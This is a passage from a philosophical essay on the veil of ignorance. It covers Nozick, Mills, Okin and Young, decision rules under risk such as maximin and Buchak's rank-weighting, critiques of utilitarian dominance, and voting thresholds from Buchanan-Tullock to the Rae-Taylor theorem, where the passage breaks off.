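In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that someone is entitled to what she owns if she acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it voluntarily transferred it to her. If someone stole it in the past, a third principle, of rectification, determines what should happen now. Nozick called principles of this kind historical, because we cannot check whether they are satisfied using only a table of how much each person has. He called principles that we can check using only such a table "end-state" principles.

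Nozick imagined a class of students who have taken an exam but do not yet know their grades. Someone tells them the total and asks them to divide it among themselves. Suppose five students earned 95, 80, 70, 60 and 45, for a total of 350. Since none of them knows which grade is hers, they will probably settle on 70 each. The student who earned 95 loses 25 points, and nobody can say that this wrongs her. Nozick thought that Rawls's parties are in the same position. They do not know who made the things they are dividing, so they treat those things like manna from heaven.

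Without knowing whose paper was whose, the students could still agree that everyone should get the grade her paper earned. Similarly, the parties could adopt Nozick's theory as a general rule. Nozick answered that a self-interested party judges even a historical rule by how she is likely to end up under it. She might choose it because it would encourage people to work, but never because the surgeon or the student is entitled to anything.

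Rawls would say that the students have earned their grades because the school had already announced how it would mark the papers. The parties, however, are choosing the marking scheme itself. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls counts rules of property and exchange among the basic institutions that principles of justice have to assess, so he does not let claims that depend on those rules decide which rules to have. He also thought it made no sense to ask how much of someone's income exceeds what she would have had in a state of nature, because people develop their abilities, and even language, only in society. History still matters in his theory once there are rules. A plumber who does the job is entitled to the agreed fee. But Rawls added, in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), that a long series of fair deals can leave later generations bargaining on very unequal terms, so the rules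 may have to include measures such as an inheritance tax.

This answer works well for the surgeon's salary, which depends on medical schools, hospitals and patent law. It is less convincing if soldiers drove a family off its farm. That seems to be a wrong whatever property rules the parties later choose, and Rawls accepted that some duties hold between people who share no institutions. Even Nozick conceded that past injustices might be great enough to justify a more extensive state for a time. He suggested that a rough rule for correcting them might favour whichever group is now worst off, if its members are the most likely to be descended from the victims.

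### Past domination and claims to repair

The political philosopher Charles Mills thought that Rawls had very little to offer victims of past racial injustice. In *Theorizing Racial Justice* (2024), the text of a 2020 lecture, Mills accepts that a party who does not know her race will reject a racist society, because she might belong to the race at the bottom. But Rawls's parties choose principles for a "well-ordered" society, in which everyone complies with just rules. Those principles forbid discrimination in advance, but they do not settle what a country owes after nearly 250 years of slavery. Rawls admitted that questions of compensation were pressing and urgent, but he left them to a later part of the theory that he never wrote.

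Mills therefore criticizes the veil less than he criticizes two other assumptions. One is that philosophers should first work out principles for an ideal society. The other is Rawls's description of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. That description does not fit a country where one race exploited another, because the exploited had no reason to join. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls says that a democratic society excludes "a caste, slave, or a racist one". Mills concludes that the theory does not apply to the United States, where race shaped property law, the courts and marriage. At one time or another, 41 states banned interracial marriage.

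The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who knew Rawls, told Mills that this was a misreading and that Rawls had thought of the United States as a racist society. Mills asked why Rawls would then knowingly produce a theory that did not fit his own country. He also pointed out that Rawls had described the United States of 1945 as a liberal democratic people, when racial segregation was still the law in much of the country. The parties' list contains no principle of repair, whether Scanlon or Mills is right about Rawls's beliefs.

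Mills did not abandon the veil. In his version, each party knows that her society has a long history of white supremacy, but does not know her own race. She fears that she might belong to the subordinate race in a society that has hardly changed, or to the dominant race in one where the others now take revenge. Mills thinks that she would choose three principles:

- End racially unequal citizenship.
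- End racial exploitation.
- End racial disrespect.

He gives the principles equal priority, unlike Rawls, who ranks his, because he thinks all three wrongs express the same refusal to treat some people as fully human. The principles would require, among other things, redrawing voting districts that dilute minority votes, compensating for the wealth that white Americans gained through discrimination, and issuing federal apologies.

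The parties also do not know how large each race is, which Mills says prevents them from maximising expected utility. This ignorance alone does not prevent it, because a party who accepts the principle of insufficient reason can assign herself an even chance of belonging to either race and calculate as before. To rule this out, Mills would need something like Rawls's argument that probabilities must be based on particular facts.

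Mills's decision to keep the choice prudential raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose that most people in a society have 20 units of wealth, while two groups have only 10. The first group lost the rest in a flood. The second lost it because the ancestors of the better-off took it by force. A party who knows this has the same reason to protect herself against either position, since she would have 10 units in both. The theft gives her an additional reason only if it has left a further harm, such as contempt for the victims' descendants, and Mills's principle against disrespect would cover that. But the second group can also claim that the others owe them the missing 10 units, which the flood victims cannot. The parties may choose a rule that repays the debt, but they would choose it as a kind of insurance. Nozick made the same complaint about the reasons the parties might have for adopting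 his theory.

### Every standpoint, or one in disguise?

Rawls had not told the parties about race, so Mills had to add this information. Feminist philosophers had already disagreed about whether omissions like this are mistakes in applying the veil of ignorance or a fault in the idea of impartiality.

Susan Moller Okin defended Rawls's veil of ignorance in *Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice* (1989). Other feminists had objected that his parties were egoists who reasoned abstractly and cared about nobody else. Okin replied that behind the veil even a self-interested party has to care how everyone fares, because she might be anyone. Okin also argued that a philosopher who uses the method must think from the "perspective of everybody, in the sense of each in turn", rather than as nobody in particular, so she needs empathy and has to listen to people whose lives are unlike hers.

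Okin also found a fault in Rawls's own use of the method. The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* described the parties as heads of families, which left them badly placed to ask whether families were just. She dropped that description, insisted that the veil hide each party's sex, and applied the principles to the division of work at home. A party who might turn out to be the spouse who gives up a career to raise the children has reason to ask what happens to that spouse after a divorce.

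Iris Marion Young argued that nobody can reason from outside every particular situation, in a chapter of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that appeared in Portuguese as *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico* (2012). In her view, people who try will keep their own assumptions but stop noticing them. If they belong to a dominant group, its outlook will pass for the universal one and help to justify letting supposedly neutral officials decide for everyone else.

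Young thought the original position makes this worse by eliminating conversation. Rawls's parties do not differ, and because they take no interest in one another, none can learn from hearing what another needs. Rawls suggested imagining a messenger who carries proposals between them and tells them when they have agreed. Young thought a philosopher who believes she has already considered every perspective sees no need to ask other people about theirs.

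Okin describes what a good user of the veil would do, and Young predicts what an actual user will do, so both could be right. The way Rawls and Okin used the veil gives Young some support. Rawls overlooked the family, and critics said that Okin in turn neglected injustices involving class, race, disability and sexual orientation. Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller Okin's "Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice"*, argues that these omissions were more than slips, because the original position offers no principled way to decide which of the countless differences between people mark out a disadvantaged group. She adds that the other feminists meant by care a response to the needs of a particular person, which is different from Okin's general benevolence. Okin never renounced the method, but Jaggar notes that her later work dropped it and relied increasingly on real discussion.

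However, Young's complaint is hard to state without some idea of impartiality. If it is wrong for a dominant group to present its outlook as neutral, this is presumably because the result is unfair to everyone else. Okin's question about the divorced spouse also exposed a bias that had survived years of real discussion among philosophers, most of whom were men. Young's argument is a strong reason to consult people before describing the positions a party might occupy, but a weaker reason to give up imagining parties who do not know their own position.

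### What general knowledge can restore

Since the parties keep their general knowledge of how societies work, they presumably know that armies seize land, that majorities exclude minorities, and that the effects can last for generations. They could therefore agree, without knowing who took what, that anyone who holds land their predecessors took by force must return it or pay for it.

General knowledge would also help with the details. Conquerors often keep the land registers, so a party who knew this would not want a court to demand written proof of ownership from the people who lost the land. But she would find it harder to set a time limit, because she would not know when the conquest in her own society took place. If she chose 50 years and it took place 80 years ago, her rule would exclude the claims she meant to protect. She might also overlook a remedy. Mills notes that Native Americans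 have demanded land and sovereignty, while African Americans have demanded reparations and affirmative action. A rule that provided only for payments would not meet the first group's demands.

Rawls lifts the veil in stages, so the delegates who later draw up the constitution learn their society's history but not their own places in it. They know much the same as the parties behind Mills's veil, so they could set the time limit and choose the remedies. Unlike Mills's parties, however, they must follow principles that Rawls's parties have already chosen. If those principles included the conditional rule, the delegates could apply it to the actual conquest. Under Rawls's two principles alone, they could help dispossessed people who were poor or lacked equal rights, but nothing would direct them to return the land.

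The designer would still have to tell the delegates what happened. The descendants of those who took the land and of those who lost it may give her different accounts, and she will have to decide between them before the delegates can begin.

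## Do rational parties all choose the same principle?

Suppose the designer of a veil has settled all these disputes by telling the parties their society's history, listing the positions they might occupy and putting the value of each position on a common scale. Rawls thought the parties would then agree on a principle, since they all reason alike from the same information and the same kind of motive.

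This conclusion follows only if a person with those aims and that information has just one rational choice, and she may have more than one if a rational person can be either bold or cautious. Two friends with the same savings may both know a business's odds of success, and one may invest while the other refuses without either making a mistake. Behind Rawls's veil, a party cannot consult her own temperament because she does not know whether she dislikes risk. But she still has to decide how much weight to give bad outcomes against good ones, and not knowing her temperament does not help her decide.

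### Two policies and three decision rules

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, compares two policies. Under Policy X, 20 per cent of people scrape by in unpleasant jobs and have a utility of 1. 50 per cent have enough money but work long, boring hours, and have a utility of 4. The wealthy who enjoy their work make up 29 per cent and have a utility of 6, and the luckiest 1 per cent have a utility of 7. Policy Y gives everyone a utility of 4.

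A party who maximises expected utility values Policy X at 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, so she narrowly prefers it to Policy Y. A party who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, 1 under X and 4 under Y, and chooses Y.

Buchak's own decision rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gains. Under Policy X, a party is sure of at least 1. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of at least another 2, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. If she weights each gain by its probability, she gets 4.01 again. Buchak lets her first adjust the probabilities with a risk function, r(p), which shows how much she cares about gains that she has only a chance *p* of getting. A cautious party might use r(p) = p². This reduces 0.8 to 0.64, 0.3 to 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.0001, and the value of Policy X becomes

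1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.1001.

She therefore chooses Y. The poorest 20 per cent now have 36 per cent of the weight in her decision. A bolder party could use the square root of *p*, which gives unlikely gains more weight.

| Decision rule | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-weighted, bold: r(p) = √p | 4.88 | 4 | X |
| Expected utility: r(p) = p | 4.01 | 4 | X |
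| Rank-weighted, cautious: r(p) = p² | 3.10 | 4 | Y |
| Maximin: r(p) = 0 unless p = 1 | 1 | 4 | Y |

The cautious party and the maximin party both choose Y here. If Y gave everyone only 3, the cautious party would switch to X, but the maximin party would keep choosing Y until it gave everyone less than 1.

Harsanyi would say that a party's dislike of risk belongs in her utilities, and that adjusting the probabilities as well is irrational. Buchak replies that even someone who knows how good and how likely each outcome is must still decide how much the worse possibilities should count. Her rule also fits a pattern of choice made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would give more to raise their chance of a prize from 90 to 100 per cent than from 40 to 50 per cent. If the prize has a utility of 10, each improvement is worth 1 under expected utility, but under Buchak's rule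 with r(p) = p², the first is worth 1.9 and the second 0.9. Choosing this way may be a mistake, but anyone who says that rational parties must agree has to show that it is.

### When should the worst case decide?

Rawls did not recommend maximin for every choice. He thought it suited situations with three features:

1. The chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities.
2. She cares little about getting more than the minimum that maximin secures.
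3. The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position has all three features that make it reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In a 1975 paper, Harsanyi tried to show that maximin was absurd. In one of his examples, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so he would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he must stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

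Rawls can agree that this would be silly, because the case lacks the first two features. The man can look up how often planes crash, and he cares a great deal about having more than a tedious job. A defender of maximin may add that the parties' choice is final while ordinary choices are not, since someone who dislikes Chicago can go home. But a fatal crash is as final as anything the parties risk, and sensible people still fly because a crash is very unlikely. So finality gives a party reason to avoid substantial risks of disaster, but it does not show that she should ignore how likely the disaster is.

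In another of Harsanyi's examples, two people have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, because he is less fortunate. It is not clear that maximin implies this. If we count only the time each patient has left, someone dies at once whichever patient gets the drug, so the worst outcomes are equal. Leximin would then break the tie in favour of the healthier patient, who would live longer with the drug.

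Rawls also said he meant maximin for a society's main institutions, not for doctors treating patients. Harsanyi found it strange that a basic moral principle should depend on the number of people involved. Rawls has the stronger argument here, since a tax system and a doctor serve different purposes, but he still has to explain why maximin is suitable for choosing a tax system.

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls gave the first feature a relatively minor role and relied mainly on the other two, so his argument depends less on what the parties know about probabilities and more on what they could lose. This change strengthens the argument against plain average utilitarianism, which might permit serfdom if the gains to others were large enough. It helps much less against a mixed principle that guarantees the basic liberties and a decent minimum income, and otherwise maximises average utility.

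Suppose the difference principle would give the least advantaged 16 and everyone else 18, while the mixed principle would give the two groups 15 and 40 respectively. If someone at 15 can live decently, a party could accept either outcome of the mixed principle. She may also care a lot about the chance of an extra 22. Maximin still selects the difference principle, but the second and third features no longer give her a reason to follow maximin. Rawls accepted that he needed other arguments for this comparison, including one from reciprocity. Maximin supports the political liberties in his first principle better than it supports his view about how equal incomes should be.

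### Choosing for a stranger

Buchak tries to restore agreement among the parties without requiring them all to maximise expected utility, and she begins with a medical example. A woman's acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the woman thinks a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. The woman could reasonably choose either treatment for her own shoulder. Buchak thinks she should choose ice for his, unless she knows that he would take the risk, or unless a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely.

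If the woman were buying him an ice cream, she could sensibly choose chocolate because most people prefer it, but she would not be entitled to apply heat just because most people would take the chance, if a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak concludes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should assume he has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She calls this the Risk Principle. It is less cautious than maximin because extreme caution can be unreasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but he gives the worst case too much importance.

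A party behind the thick veil does not know her own attitude to risk, so she is in effect choosing for a stranger. If all the parties follow the Risk Principle, they will use the same cautious risk function and reach the same decision. Society should then give more weight to the interests of worse-off people, but some weight to everyone's. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism.

Her argument for the Risk Principle depends on how well one could answer complaints. If the woman used heat and it left her acquaintance in intense pain, he can ask why she did not use ice, and "it might have been a spasm" is a poor answer. She has a better answer if she used ice and it left him in moderate pain, because she can say "it might have been a pulled muscle." In a society, people who would have done better under another policy can also complain, and the complaints of the worse off need stronger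 answers. Better-off people might accept 20 units less so that worse-off people could have 10 more, but they might not accept 2,000 less for the same benefit. The difference principle would demand that sacrifice if the benefit went to the worst off.

This middle position is attractive, but the parties can agree on it only if they know how much caution is reasonable. Suppose the alternative to Policy X gives everyone 3. A party with r(p) = p² values X at 3.10 and chooses it, while a party with r(p) = p³ values X at 2.59 and chooses the alternative. Buchak admits that there may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution. If the line falls between these two functions, someone has to specify that before the parties can agree.

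Buchak acknowledges that the agreement also comes from a moral principle about choosing for others, rather than from rationality alone. She mentions that one could instead give the parties the median risk attitude in their actual society. She thinks this would give extra weight to both the very worst off and the very best off, which few philosophers have defended.

Other writers dispute whether an individual's rational choice is the right model. Gustafsson argued that the parties would reject the difference principle because it gives implausible results whether they apply it *ex ante* or *ex post*. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that he assumes in his models that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. They add that fairness takes priority over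 rationality in the original position. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also rejects Gustafsson's argument. If fairness limits the parties' choice in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence of what rational people would choose, because it depends partly on a moral judgement about what they may consider.

### Policies with uncertain results

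Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, examines policies with uncertain results. In his examples, a policy affects two people, Cat and Dan, and its results depend on which of two equally likely states of the world occurs. Everyone is equally cautious and gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse of two equally likely possibilities and one-quarter to the better, which corresponds to r(p) = p².

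| Policy | Cat, state 1 | Dan, state 1 | Cat, state 2 | Dan, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| E | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

One method is to score the distribution in each state and then weigh the two states cautiously. Policy C scores 20 in both states, so its overall score is 20. Policy D scores 16.25 in state 1 and 30 in state 2, which gives 19.69 overall, so C ranks higher. But Cat values C at 27.5 and D at 30, while Dan values them at 12.5 and 16.25. Both prefer D, and would still prefer it if they were less cautious, because D gives each of them at least as good a chance as C of reaching any given level of welfare.

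The opposite method is to work out what the policy is worth to each person and then give more weight to the person with worse prospects. Policy D is worth 30 to Cat and 16.25 to Dan, so it again scores 19.69. Policy E is worth 20 to each and scores 20, so this method ranks E above D. Yet D produces the better distribution whichever state occurs, scoring 16.25 against E's 12.5 in state 1 and 30 against E's 27.5 in state 2.

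Nebel argues that the veil leads to a third method, which can go wrong in both ways. A party who knows neither who she is nor which state will occur faces four equally likely outcomes. With the same degree of caution, she weights them 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst to best. Suppose Policy F gives Cat 40 in either state and gives Dan 10 or 30, depending on the state, while Policy G gives Cat 42 in either state and gives Dan 12 or 25. Cat prefers G, and so does Dan, who values F at 15 and G at 15.25. But the party behind the veil values F at 23.75 and G at 23.56, so she chooses F.

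They disagree because Dan gives little weight to 30, his better outcome, while the party gives it nearly as much weight as his 10. For the party, 30 is one of the two worst outcomes, since Cat always gets more. The same figures can also produce the second kind of failure. Suppose that in state 1 Cat and Dan each get 40 under F or 42 under G, and that the other figures are what they get in state 2. G then has the better distribution in both states, but the party still chooses F.

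These results are especially awkward for Buchak, because she wants the choice to be justifiable to each person. Neither Cat nor Dan would accept F over G on grounds of caution. Buchak could make the party cautious only about who she is and let her use expected utility for uncertainty about the state of the world. But Buchak's argument for caution began with uncertainty about the state of a man's shoulder, so it would be odd to drop caution about the state of the world and keep it only about identity.

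### Unknown chances

The value of Policy X under Buchak's rule also depends on the size of each group, which Weithman thinks the parties could not always know. If only 10 per cent of people were at the bottom and 60 per cent were at 4, the cautious party would value Policy X at 3.61 instead of 3.10.

In a later article, Buchak argues that having this information would not make the parties partial. Weithman replies that if the parties are choosing the fundamental principles of a society, the original position must represent more demanding moral ideals as well as impartiality, and that these ideals rule out this kind of knowledge. He allows that Buchak's approach may suit other questions about distribution. For example, a hospital that knows how many patients have each illness could use rank weights to divide its budget.

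Parties might have some idea of their chances without knowing them exactly. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explores this case, starting with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Someone who would win $10 on heads may think heads equally likely with either coin, yet pay more to bet on the fair one. Economists call this preference for known chances over unknown ones ambiguity aversion, and experiments have found it in many students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

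Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. A risk-averse person dislikes a wider spread of prizes with the same average. With the first coin, the chance of winning is exactly one half, while with the second it is either zero or one, which is a wider spread of chances with the same average. He then uses Buchak's Risk Principle to argue that if reasonable people can be averse to ambiguity, parties who adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude must be averse to it too. Some decision theorists think ambiguity aversion is irrational, and others accept it for private choices but not for public ones.

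Neither expected utility nor Buchak's rule can represent this attitude. In the theory that Stefánsson uses instead, the value of an outcome can depend on how likely it was. Behind the veil, the chance of belonging to a group corresponds to the group's share of the population, so the value of belonging to it can depend on the whole distribution:

**Value of a distribution = the sum, over all groups, of each group's share × the value of belonging to that group in that distribution.**

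In Stefánsson's example, being in a well-off group is worth 9 and being in a less well-off group is worth 4, ignoring the distribution. In a society divided equally between the two groups, these values might fall to 3 and 2, giving the society a value of 2.5. A well-off person then contributes less to the value of a divided society than to the value of one where everyone is well off. Stefánsson calls the theory distribution-sensitive utilitarianism and regards this version as egalitarian.

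Ambiguity aversion leads to an unusual sort of egalitarianism. An ambiguity-averse party prefers a known 50% chance of an excellent life to a gamble that either guarantees her one or rules it out. She therefore prefers a society where half the people have excellent lives and half have barely tolerable ones to a gamble with even chances that everyone's life will be excellent or everyone's will be barely tolerable. Many egalitarians would prefer the gamble, because nobody would end up worse off than anyone else.

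Stefánsson does not claim that the parties must accept his theory. A utilitarian could take the result as a reason to think rational parties are indifferent to ambiguity, or as a reason to give up the veil. He also suggests that the argument may be too sensitive to "subtle modelling choices" to settle which theory is right.

### Can utilitarianism make everyone better off?

In *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Chung (2022) quotes this suggestion and looks for an argument that does not depend on such choices. Chung accepts that rationality alone does not require maximin, expected utility or Buchak's rule. But it does require a party to choose an option that is better in some positions and worse in none. If utilitarianism made everyone better off than Rawls's principles would, the parties could choose it without agreeing about probability or risk.

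Chung models a society with two groups. The less productive group earns 1 for each unit of working time, and the more productive group earns β, which is greater than 1. The government taxes the second group and gives the money to the first. People choose how long to work, and their welfare is their leisure plus the square root of their income. A utilitarian government sets a tax rate of (β − 1)/2β to maximise total welfare. A Rawlsian government maximises the lower of the two incomes. Several tax rates achieve this in the model, and Chung assigns it the highest, (β − 1)/β. Chung finds that both groups are better off under the utilitarian rate whenever β is greater than 3.

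The result depends on allowing working time to be negative. Under Chung's formula, when β is 3, the less productive group works for −1/4 of a unit under either government, which counts as extra leisure and raises their welfare. Shibata and Wiens (2025), in *Utilitarianism does not dominate*, identify this error and show that the main result disappears once working time cannot fall below zero.

The case where β is 4 shows the problem. The welfare figures below exclude the welfare everyone would get from leisure alone if nobody worked.

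| | Tax rate | Less productive group | More productive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung's formulas, utilitarian | 37.5% | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Chung's formulas, Rawlsian | 75% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| No negative work, utilitarian | 27.6% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| No negative work, Rawlsian | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With Chung's formulas, both groups do better under utilitarianism. If negative work is ruled out, the less productive group does better under Rawls's principles and the more productive group under utilitarianism, which is the ordinary conflict that Chung hoped to avoid. When the less productive group stops working, its welfare depends only on its income. The Rawlsian government maximises that income, so a utilitarian government cannot make the group better off.

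Shibata and Wiens also object that Chung's Rawlsian government chooses an inefficient tax rate when it need not. In Chung's own model, raising the rate above 50 per cent makes both groups worse off, because the more productive group works so much less. Even if we allow negative work, a 50 per cent rate would give the less productive group 1.25, which is more than it gets under the utilitarian rate. Chung anticipates that a Rawlsian might adopt the utilitarian rate because it helps the less productive, and answers that under Rawls's publicity condition the society would then be a utilitarian one. That answer does not apply to a government that openly chooses 50 per cent for the sake of the less productive group.

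Chung's evidence that β is above 3 in real societies is doubtful too. He uses the ratio of the richest fifth's income to the poorest fifth's, which was 9.4 in the United States and 3.5 in Ukraine, where it was the lowest of about 150 countries. But in his model, the ratio of incomes without taxes is β², because the more productive group also works longer. A ratio of 3.5 therefore implies a β of about 1.9. Chung is right that the parties could agree on an option that was better in every position, but he has not shown that utilitarianism is that option.

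### Three children and a flute

The parties could disagree even if they all felt the same about risk. Amartya Sen gives an example in *The Idea of Justice*, in which three children argue over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no other toys. Carla spent months making the flute. Sen thinks a utilitarian would have some reason to favour Anne, an egalitarian would favour Bob, and a libertarian would favour Carla. Each child has a serious argument that an impartial person could accept, so removing bias need not leave only one answer.

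A party who might be any of the children could try to work out which arrangement she would prefer. Suppose Anne and Carla start with 10 units of welfare each and Bob with 3, and the flute would add 6 to Anne's welfare, 3 to Bob's or 4 to Carla's. If she maximizes expected utility, she will choose to give the flute to Anne, because the total is then 29 rather than 26 or 27. If she follows maximin, she will choose Bob, because the worst-off child then has 6 instead of 3. Neither calculation includes Carla's claim to the flute as its maker, which is the kind of claim Nozick thought the parties would overlook.

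Rawls could reply that the parties are choosing principles for a whole society, not deciding who gets a flute. But Sen's three reasons also apply to whole societies, where people disagree about talent, need and who produced what. Chung cites a related argument by Ryan Muldoon and colleagues (2014) that people may keep different perspectives behind the veil, so one party selected at random could not represent them all. Rawls later accepted that reasonable citizens may support any of a family of liberal conceptions of justice, of which his own is one. This is a sensible concession, but it reduces the role of the original position, which was meant for choosing between such conceptions.

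### Choosing how to choose

Adding an option to the parties' list can change their choice even if none of them wants the new option. One decision rule, minimax regret, tells a party to minimise the largest gap between what she gets and what she could have got in the same position. Suppose she may turn out to be a worker or an owner:

| Option | Worker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 7 |
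| R | 9 | 1 |

If only P and Q are on the list, her largest possible regret is 2 under P, if she is a worker, and 3 under Q, if she is an owner, so she chooses P. Adding R raises a worker's regret to 5 under P and 3 under Q, while R could leave her with a regret of 9, so she now chooses Q. But if she compares the options in pairs, as Rawls's parties do, P beats both of the others. She therefore needs to know both what is on the list and whether to compare the options in pairs or all at once. Maximin and expected utility avoid this problem. Maximin ranks Q above P, and expected utility with equal chances ranks P above Q, whether or not R is available.

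If the parties tried to settle such disputes by choosing a decision rule behind the veil, they would need a decision rule to make that choice. Suppose they know that the rule they choose will decide between Policies X and Y. A party who maximises expected utility sees that her rule leads to X, with an expected utility of 4.01, while maximin leads to Y, with an expected utility of 4, so she keeps her rule. A party who follows maximin sees that maximising expected utility could leave her with 1, while maximin guarantees 4, so she keeps hers. Each party has relied on her own rule to justify keeping it. If they appeal to a further rule for choosing between rules, they will need a reason to choose that one too.

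The parties can stop this regress by arguing about the rules directly. For example, they might reject a rule that sometimes makes everyone worse off, or one that forbids anyone to board a plane. Nebel's and Harsanyi's objections are of this kind. These objections might show that some rules are unreasonable, but they rely on what people find acceptable in particular cases, and equally well-informed people may disagree about those cases.

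### What would every party reject?

Expected utility, maximin and Buchak's rule all reject an option if another is better for every position. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) describes a curve of the distributions that different tax rates would produce, starting from an equal division. Every other distribution on the curve gives both the more and the less advantaged groups more than the equal division does. Parties who feel no envy would therefore reject the equal division, although they might disagree about which of the others to choose. For example, the equal division might give both groups 10, while the alternatives give the less and more advantaged groups 12 and 14, 15 and 20, or 13 and 30. All three rules reject the equal division and the option of 12 and 14, because both groups get more from 15 and 20. Maximin then selects 15 and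 20, while expected utility selects 13 and 30 if the groups are the same size.

The veil also lets the parties reject some options that benefit particular people. Suppose a city has equal numbers of landlords and tenants. One housing law gives landlords 2 and tenants 8, while another gives landlords 9 and tenants 3. Tenants who know they are tenants will prefer the first. A party with an equal chance of being anyone will prefer the second under any of the three rules, because the worse-off half of the city gets 3 instead of 2 and the better-off half gets 9 instead of 8. Her preference depends on counting landlords and tenants equally, but not on her attitude to risk.

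This kind of comparison does not rule out every serious injustice. Suppose equal rights would give each of 100 people 6, while persecuting ten of them would give the other 90 7 and leave the victims with 1. Persecution is not worse in every position, and its average is 6.4, so a party who maximises expected utility will choose it. A party with r(p) = p² values it at 5.86 and chooses equal rights, as does a party who follows maximin. The designer could correct the figures if she thinks they underestimate what the victims suffer, or remove persecution from the list on moral grounds. But if the figures are right and the option is on the list, the parties' decision rule determines whether they protect the minority.

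Buchak suggests that people with different attitudes to risk might still agree on some policies. Suppose the parties accept any degree of caution between expected utility and r(p) = p³ as reasonable. They will all choose Policy X if the alternative gives everyone 2.5, and they will all choose the alternative if it gives everyone 4.5. If it gives everyone an amount between 2.59 and 4.01, some will choose X and others will not, even though none of them knows her own position.

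## What happens when the thing chosen is a voting rule?

Parties who cannot agree on a policy may still agree on a way of choosing one. They can leave the choice between Policy X and its alternative to a vote of the people who will live under the result. But they then have to decide how many votes a change should need, and a higher threshold favors people who like things as they are over people who want change.

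### The veil of uncertainty

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how people who know exactly who they are could agree on a voting rule. They pointed out that a voting rule applies to a long series of decisions that nobody can foresee. A resident of Luke and Matthew's building may know that she plays the cello and dislikes dogs, but not whether she will be on the winning side when the residents vote on the roof, the lift and the garden over the next thirty years. She therefore has little reason to want a rule that favours one faction.

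Economists call this a veil of uncertainty. Unlike Rawls's veil, it does not require anyone to imagine forgetting anything. People could also make a real agreement behind it, which would avoid Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract. The drawback is that they must actually be uncertain. To rig the rule in her favour, the cellist would have to predict which issues will come up and how each rule would settle them, and then persuade everyone else to accept her choice. That is usually difficult, but it is easy for someone in a group that always votes together and always wins.

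Buchanan and Tullock assume that the choice of a voting rule must be unanimous. They admit they assume this partly to avoid having to ask endlessly which rule people should use to choose a rule.

### Losing votes and reaching agreement

In their theory, each person weighs two costs. External costs are the harms she expects from decisions others make against her wishes. They fall as more votes are required, and they disappear under unanimity because she can veto anything that would harm her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more votes are required. She chooses the threshold that minimizes the total of the two.

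Suppose a town has 100 voters, and one of them expects these costs from decisions about parks and street lighting:

| Votes needed | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 51 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

In a town of 100 voters, if a single vote were enough, anyone could order repairs to her own street and make the other taxpayers pay most of the bill, so the town would spend far too much on streets. If a proposal needs 67 votes, its supporters can ignore someone who demands too much and ask somebody else. If it needs all 100, every voter can demand the whole benefit in exchange for her vote, and the town may never agree on anything.

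In this example, the voter chooses a threshold of 67. For decisions that could take away her house, the external costs might be four times as high. The totals would then be 200, 85, 50, 42 and 80, and she would choose a threshold of 90. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a sensible constitution will have more than one voting rule, with stricter rules for decisions that could do more damage. They also see no general reason to expect the total cost to be lowest at a simple majority of 51 per cent.

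### The Rae–Taylor theorem

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae gave an argument that does single out majority rule. He asked which rule would give someone the best chance of getting her way if she did not know what she would want. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, supplied the proof. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- People vote for or against a change to the status quo.
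- Each person is as likely to want the change as to oppose it.
- Each person's wishes are independent of everyone else's.
- Getting one's way matters equally to everyone, whether that means making a change or preventing one.

Suppose that a change passes if at least *s* of the *n* voters support it. Each voter's chance of getting her way is then

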